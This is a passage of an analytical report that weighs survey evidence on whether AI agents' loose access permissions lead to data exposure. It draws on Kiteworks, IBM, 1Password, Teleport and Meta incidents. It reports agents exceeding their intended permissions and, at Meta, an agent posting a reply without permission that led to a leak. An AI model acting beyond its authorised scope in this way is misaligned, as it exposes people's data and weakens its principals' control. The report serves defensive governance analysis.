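Kiteworks is also the main source for regional comparisons. The last column below gives the share of respondents who scored at least 50 on both general data security and AI governance, calculated from the ratios in Kiteworks' text.

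| Region | Respondents | General data security | Both scores at least 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 147 | 38 | 25 |
| Europe | 258 | 40 | 16 |
| Middle East | 54 | 36 | 15 |

North America's lead over Europe is only just larger than chance would explain, and its lead over the Middle East could be due to chance. The 15% figure for the Middle East represents about eight organisations, and another table in the report implies only five.

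Kiteworks is also unclear about which respondents it counted as European. It gives the group's size as 231 when describing the sample and 258 when comparing regions. The difference of 27 equals the number of respondents it lists elsewhere under "other" regions, so it may have counted them as European.

If the result is right, it counts against the view that regulation produces better controls, because European companies face the GDPR and the EU AI Act. Kiteworks concludes that these rules have produced compliance work but not better technical controls. That may be right, but the Act's main duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when Kiteworks ran the survey. The mix of industries may also differ between regions, and Kiteworks doesn't adjust for this.

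An earlier Kiteworks survey is too small to show that France, Germany or the UK lags in detecting unusual behaviour by AI. Digitalisation World's *European organisations face AI security gaps* reports that 32% of organisations in France, 35% in Germany and 37% in the UK could detect it, against 40% worldwide. The survey had only 225 respondents in eight regions, according to Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report*. If respondents were evenly split, each region had about 28, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points.

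The United States does less well in Okta's survey, as reported in Kiteworks' *AI Agents Now Touch Twice the Data Anyone Approved*. Only 12% of American security chiefs said they fully agreed with their board and fellow executives about how much AI risk is acceptable, compared with 31% worldwide. A company can have strong controls despite such disagreement, which may even arise because the security chief insists on them. Still, the result suggests that North America's lead depends on what a survey measures.

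### Experience with agents

Companies that run many agents have had more chances to discover what goes wrong and have more reason to pay for proper controls, but they have also had more chances to grant access carelessly. The published surveys give only indirect evidence of which effect is stronger.

KPMG's main series weakly supports the first, since leaders chose more safeguards in the same quarter of 2025 that deployment rose. However, a change in the respondents or the questionnaire may explain this. The UK results are also consistent with it, since state education has adopted AI more widely than business has and more often has safeguards.

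The pattern does not hold within education. Colleges had the highest rates of both adoption and safeguards, but universities were second in adoption and last in safeguards. The comparison covers only four groups, two of them very small, so neither result is strong evidence.

Technology companies, the largest sector group in Kiteworks' survey, have an AI governance score of 35, which is the survey average. If familiarity with AI led to better control of it, they should score well above that. Kiteworks says these companies have deployed AI faster than they have learned to govern it. This is a reasonable guess, but Kiteworks doesn't publish the deployment rates by sector that would support it.

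Experience may also lead to fewer checks. Anthropic found that the experienced coding-agent users it studied relied more on full automatic approval than the less experienced ones. A company could likewise drop its checks as its agents prove useful.

Firms that run AI agents in production don't always put tight limits on what those agents can access. In 1Password's survey of large US firms, 46% of respondents said they ran agents in production, and 71% said those agents could routinely reach sensitive information. Some of that access is necessary, as it is for an agent that issues refunds. Comparing firms in their first year with agents to firms in their third would give better evidence of the effect of experience.

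Kiteworks found that 70% of organisations using AI had at least three different uses in production, but it gives no separate scores for this group, which a similar comparison would need. Even with those scores, a link between more agents and better controls would not show which led to the other, since a company with good controls can deploy agents with less fear.

Board engagement may matter more than any of these characteristics. In its earlier survey, Kiteworks (2025) found that organisations whose boards were not engaged with AI governance were 26 percentage points less likely to limit agents to authorised tasks and data. It calls this the strongest correlation in the survey, ahead of industry, region and size. The gap is about twice what chance would explain in a sample of 225.

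But Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk* also found, in the same survey, gaps of 20 to 32 points on every AI measure between organisations with and without good audit trails. This suggests that some companies are better organised than others and tend to have every safeguard, including an interested board. A company that only put AI on its board's agenda might therefore see little improvement.

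### Who is missing from the surveys

The largest gap in the evidence is on small firms. KPMG, EMA and Syskit surveyed only larger organisations. Kiteworks suggests that small organisations which invest in governance "do so decisively", but it had only nine respondents from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, too few to support that claim.

A small firm can now connect an agent to its mailbox and payment account as easily as a large one can. DSIT points out that many cyber security surveys miss small firms because they target people with IT or security jobs. In its own survey, only 3% of the people answering for the smallest businesses had a specific IT role. At such a firm, the owner often decides what an agent may read, and may not know what an access token is.

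Data on public bodies is nearly as scarce. DSIT excludes all of them except schools, colleges and universities, so its results don't cover local councils, the tax authority or public hospitals, which hold some of the most sensitive records in the country. Kiteworks' federal government group of about 18 respondents is too small to fill the gap, and its low score might change considerably with another 18.

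Survey data is also sparse outside North America and Europe. Deloitte's and Illumio's surveys were international, but their headline figures combine results from all regions. Kiteworks labels its 54 remaining respondents "Middle East" in some places and "Middle East & Africa" in others, so it is unclear whether any were African. It lists no separate group for Asia or Latin America.

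## Whether missing restrictions lead to exposed data

Many large companies give their agents more access than a task requires, but excess access doesn't always lead to a leak. The refund agent could have access to 2,000,000 customer records for years and open only the ones it needs. Any agent may make a mistake or follow an attacker's instruction, and restricting its access limits the data it can then expose. This is a sound argument for restrictions, but it isn't evidence of how many real leaks start this way, or how many would have happened by another route even if the agent's access had been narrow.

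### IBM's 92%

The best-known figures come from an annual study of data breaches that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts for IBM. The latest edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). IBM, which sells security software, sponsored and analysed the study. About one in five of the organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, and IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of this group lacked proper AI access controls.

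IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that 97% of organisations that had an AI breach lacked proper controls. The lower figure in 2026 is weak evidence of progress because the change depends on a few organisations. In 2025, about two of the 78 organisations that had an AI breach (13% of the 600 studied) had proper controls, compared with about ten of 126 in 2026. Ponemon also recruits different organisations each year.

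IBM treats the missing controls as a cause. "Ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached", IBM (2025) wrote when it announced the 97% figure. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes the newer report as calling the outcome of weak identity controls "predictable". Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) goes further and says the report proves that governance failures are driving costs. Its evidence includes an average cost of $5.33 million for breaches involving AI, compared with $4.70 million for other breaches. But supporting that claim requires comparing companies with and without controls, and these figures only compare breaches with and without AI.

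The 92% figure has the same weakness. If 92% of comparable organisations without an AI breach also lacked proper controls, it would not be evidence that the controls make any difference.

### The missing comparison

IBM also reports that only 40% of organisations use access controls on AI models and data, so 60% apparently do not. If the 40% and the 92% measured the same controls in the same organisations, the comparison would go like this:

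1. Of the 602 organisations, about 361 lacked controls and 241 had them.
2. Of the 126 with an AI breach, about 116 lacked controls and 10 had them.
3. The rate of AI breaches was therefore about 32% without controls (116 ÷ 361) and 4% with them (10 ÷ 241).

The ratio of the two rates is (0.92 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.08 ÷ 0.40), or about 7.7, and an association that strong would be hard to dismiss.

The bases seem to match, because Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full report, gives the 40% as a share of all the breached organisations. The definitions probably differ, however. According to Emerging Europe, "proper" controls include role-based access and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company that protects its AI system with passwords alone could therefore count towards the 40% with access controls and,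 after an AI breach, towards the 92% without proper ones.

If so, fewer than 40% of all the organisations had proper controls, and the ratio shrinks quickly:

| Share of all 602 with proper controls | AI breach rate without them, relative to the rate with them |
|---|---|
| 40% | 7.7 times |
| 30% | 4.9 times |
| 20% | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 8% | Equal |

The ratio could also be too low, because the 60% may include organisations that use no AI. These organisations have no AI access controls but cannot suffer a breach of their AI, so counting them makes going without controls look safer than it is. If a tenth of the 602 used no AI, the ratio would rise from 7.7 to 9.2.

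For 2025 there is a comparable figure for one country, India, where 37% of the organisations studied had AI access controls, according to Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025). Comparing this with the worldwide 97% gives an odds ratio of about 19, but the calculation mixes India with the rest of the world and depends on the two organisations that had an AI breach despite proper controls.

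### Which controls and which breaches

Even a reliable ratio would be little evidence of what agents are permitted to do. Multifactor authentication checks the people who sign in, and role-based access usually determines which staff may use or change a system. Both control people's access to the AI, while a single-order token limits the data the AI can reach. The retailer could require a second proof of identity from every clerk who uses the refund agent and still give the agent access to every customer's record.

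IBM reports that the two most common causes of the breaches, at 27% each, were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads. A narrow token would limit what an attacker could take through a compromised plug-in, but it would not protect a cloud folder left open to the internet, because the attacker could read the folder without going through the agent.

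Not every AI breach exposes data. In a report by IBM, 31% of organisations with an AI-related incident said attackers gained unauthorised access to sensitive data, and 29% reported a loss of data integrity, meaning that data was altered or corrupted. IBM's 2025 announcement of the report said that 60% of such incidents led to compromised data, about twice the share that reported unauthorised access. The 60% looks like the sum of the two figures. Respondents could choose both answers, so the share with either problem could be anywhere from 31% to 60%.

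### Studying only the victims

Every organisation in IBM's sample had a breach of some kind, so those without an AI breach are not typical companies. This can make missing controls appear linked to AI breaches even if they are not.

A study that includes only breached companies can make AI access controls seem effective when they are not. For example, if 1,000 companies have controls that do nothing and 1,000 have no controls, 20 companies in each group might have an AI breach. Large companies may be more likely to have the controls and also attract more ordinary attacks, so other breaches might hit another 180 companies with controls and 80 without. The study would then find AI breaches at 10% of the breached companies with controls (20 of 200) and 20% of those without (20 of 100), so the controls would seem to halve the risk. If the controls also prevented ordinary breaches, the bias would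 instead understate their benefit.

Ponemon also asked its questions after the incidents. A security manager whose AI system has leaked customer records will probably not call its controls proper, since they failed. An investigation may also find missing controls that companies without an incident have not looked for. Both effects raise the 92% figure.

IBM warns in its 2025 report that the sampling was not scientific, so margins of error don't apply, and that the sample probably leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. It also says that factors left out of the analysis might explain the results. To do better, researchers would have to record the controls at a group of companies first, then track which ones had a breach.

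### Agents that go beyond their limits

Several surveys cover agents directly and include companies that have had no breach. They mostly measure whether agents went beyond what someone intended, which is closer to the question of permissions.

Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that agents access unapproved data at 41% of the organisations in 1Password's 2026 survey, and that they access "roughly twice as much" as the organisation has approved. The doubling comes from a chart that compares the types of data agents are allowed to access with the types they can access in practice, so it seems to count how many respondents named each type. If 20% said agents were allowed to use personnel data and 40% said agents could reach it, the chart would show a doubling, but not how many personnel files an agent had opened.

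Atwell also concedes that nobody can offer more than a "best guess" about which systems agents access. One IT executive in the survey described an agent that pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad, which led to inaccurate reporting that took a while to trace. The executive mentions no leak, so the excess access seems to have done harm without exposing data.

The figure is higher in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Zenity paid for the survey and helped write its questionnaire. Of the 445 IT and security professionals who responded in September and November 2025, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, describes such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone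 who didn't answer "never", including the 39% who gave neither answer and may not have known.

A working permission check stops an agent from exceeding the permissions it actually has, so an agent that exceeds its intended permissions has usually received more access than anyone meant to give it, or has found a way around the check. The 53% figure therefore partly measures carelessly granted access, which makes it better evidence about missing restrictions than a general count of AI incidents.

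Companies were already reporting such problems in 2025, when 80% of those surveyed by SailPoint, an identity-security company, said their agents had taken unintended actions. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise*, 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems and 33% said they had accessed inappropriate or sensitive data. A year later, EMA's figure for actions outside an agent's scope was 65%. The four surveys used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the problem is growing.

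### From excess access to exposure

Fewer respondents report that data was exposed. In SailPoint's survey, 31% said agents had shared data inappropriately. In 1Password's survey, 19% of developers who use agents had encountered data leaks or privacy problems. Of all respondents to that survey, 27% reported a security incident or breach from overprivileged "non-human identities", but this term also covers API keys and service accounts unrelated to AI.

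In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 65% of organisations reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year, and 61% reported data exposure as an effect. If the 61% is a share of the organisations with an incident, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed. In the Alliance's Zenity survey, 47% had a security incident involving an agent. The Alliance ran both surveys within about half a year of each other, so the 18-point gap gives some idea of how much the wording and the choice of respondents can affect the results.

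BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, surveyed security leaders about AI tools in general. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure*, reports that 47% of them had experienced exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool, and that 77% of these incidents involved a tool the company had approved. Although 98% of the organisations had a policy on using AI, only 56% backed it with comprehensive technical controls. Coker doesn't report how exposure differed between organisations with and without these controls, so the reported figures don't show whether the controls reduce it.

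Respondents may also be unable to count these incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found in its survey for Aembit that more than two-thirds of organisations cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Only 52% of the companies in SailPoint's survey could track and audit all the data that agents used or shared. Companies probably miss some leaks by agents and blame others on employees. A company with better logs will find more incidents, so it may look less safe in a survey than a company that records nothing.

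### Tight and loose permissions compared

Unlike the other surveys, one from Teleport, which sells identity software, compares incident rates by how much access organisations give their AI systems. Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 security and infrastructure leaders for it in December 2025. Teleport (2026) reports an incident rate of 76% at organisations with over-privileged AI systems, about 4.5 times the 17% rate at those that limited AI to the privileges needed for the task.

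Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 59 points, even if the group with tight permissions was small. That group's size can be estimated from Teleport's finding that 70% of organisations give AI more access than a person would get for the same task. If those are the over-privileged organisations, the incident rates in the two groups imply an overall rate of 58%, close to the 59% Teleport reports. The group with tight permissions would then be about 60 organisations, roughly ten of which had an incident. If the samples were random, groups of these sizes would give a margin of error of about 12 points on the gap.

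The wording is a larger problem, because the 59% includes leaders who only "strongly suspect" an incident, and an incident need not have exposed any data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* notes that Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure includes compliance automation and communication between machines. The same person also judged both the permissions and the incidents. A manager whose agent has just deleted a database will probably say it had too much access, while a manager with an identical agent and no accident may think its permissions are about right.

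A third factor may also explain both answers. Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports an incident rate of 72% among organisations confident in their AI deployments and 33% among the rest. A more likely explanation than confidence itself is that confident companies use more AI, which gives them more chances for something to go wrong. They may also grant broader permissions.

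Most of Teleport's gap could appear even if permissions had no effect, because companies that use AI heavily might have both looser permissions and more incidents. For example, 80% of heavy users and 20% of light users might have an incident, whatever permissions they grant. If heavy users made up 90% of the companies with loose permissions and 10% of those with tight ones, the incident rates would be 74% and 26%. Companies are unlikely to divide that neatly, so permissions probably account for part of the gap. Teleport calls the scope of access the strongest predictor of incidents, ahead of the sophistication of the AI and the maturity of the organisation. But scope of access could predict incidents because it is correlated with another cause, such as the number of agents a company runs, and the published rates don't compare companies with equal numbers of agents.

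Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because researchers run the same attacks with and without a restriction. In the FLOWSH tests, for example, every attack succeeded against the unrestricted agent and none succeeded against the restricted one. Such results leave little doubt that a restriction can prevent exposure when an attack reaches the agent, but they don't show how often such attacks or mistakes occur at real companies.

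A large company could test whether missing restrictions lead to exposed data by introducing single-record tokens in a randomly chosen half of its support teams and leaving the rest unchanged for three months. It could then use the logs to count how often each half's agents opened a record unrelated to the ticket. Because the teams would be chosen at random, neither confidence nor heavy use of AI could explain a large difference.

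### Meta's forum post, March 2026

Two incidents at Meta show how hard it can be to decide which restriction was missing. In March 2026 an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted a reply without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on a report by The Information. An employee followed the agent's incorrect advice, and large amounts of company and user data became accessible to engineers who were not authorised to see it.

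Meta confirmed the leak, according to the Guardian article *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (Down, 2026). The company rated it "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. The leak lasted nearly two hours according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), and more than two according to ITPro.

The most obvious missing safeguard is a requirement that the colleague approve the agent's reply before the software posts it. The colleague could then have read the reply first. Whether that would have prevented the leak depends on whether the colleague would have spotted the error, and someone who asks an agent for help may not know the answer. The colleague might also have approved the post, or copied the advice into the forum by hand.

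A check on the later step would probably have been more reliable. An employee was able to make a change that opened a large amount of user data to other staff. If the system had required the data's owner to confirm such changes, the owner could have refused this one, whatever the source of the advice. A software rule that rejected such changes outright would not have required anyone to notice the problem.

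Narrower data permissions would probably not have prevented the leak at Meta, even if they had limited the agent to public documents. In the published accounts, the agent gave advice and a person with legitimate access carried it out. A survey would still count this as an agent incident with data exposure, so the vendors' figures must include some incidents that least privilege for agents would not have stopped.

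### Meta's employee-tracking data, June 2026

The second exposure involved data that Meta had collected to train AI. In April 2026 the company began tracking activity on employees' work laptops under its Model Capability Initiative. Employee data in 45,000 tables had been exposed, according to a June internal security notice reported in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The tables held private conversations, performance data and the full text of employees' prompts. OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026) records that the data was open to all staff and that Meta suspended the programme.

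Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. If so, the data was exposed but perhaps not misused. By the company's account, Meta could also have told a survey in May that it had safeguards for this data. As with the Copilot fault earlier in the year, configuring or intending a control did not guarantee that it worked.

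None of these accounts describes an agent opening the tables, so the missing restriction was on the data itself. If the tables had been closed by default, with access only for named people and programs, the data would not have been exposed unless someone opened them by mistake. Asking someone from an unrelated department to try to read a table before the programme started could have caught such a mistake. Another manager's approval of the project would have helped only if that manager had insisted on this test.

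A workplace assistant connected to the 45,000 tables could have made the consequences worse by searching all of them to answer an employee's ordinary question about a colleague.
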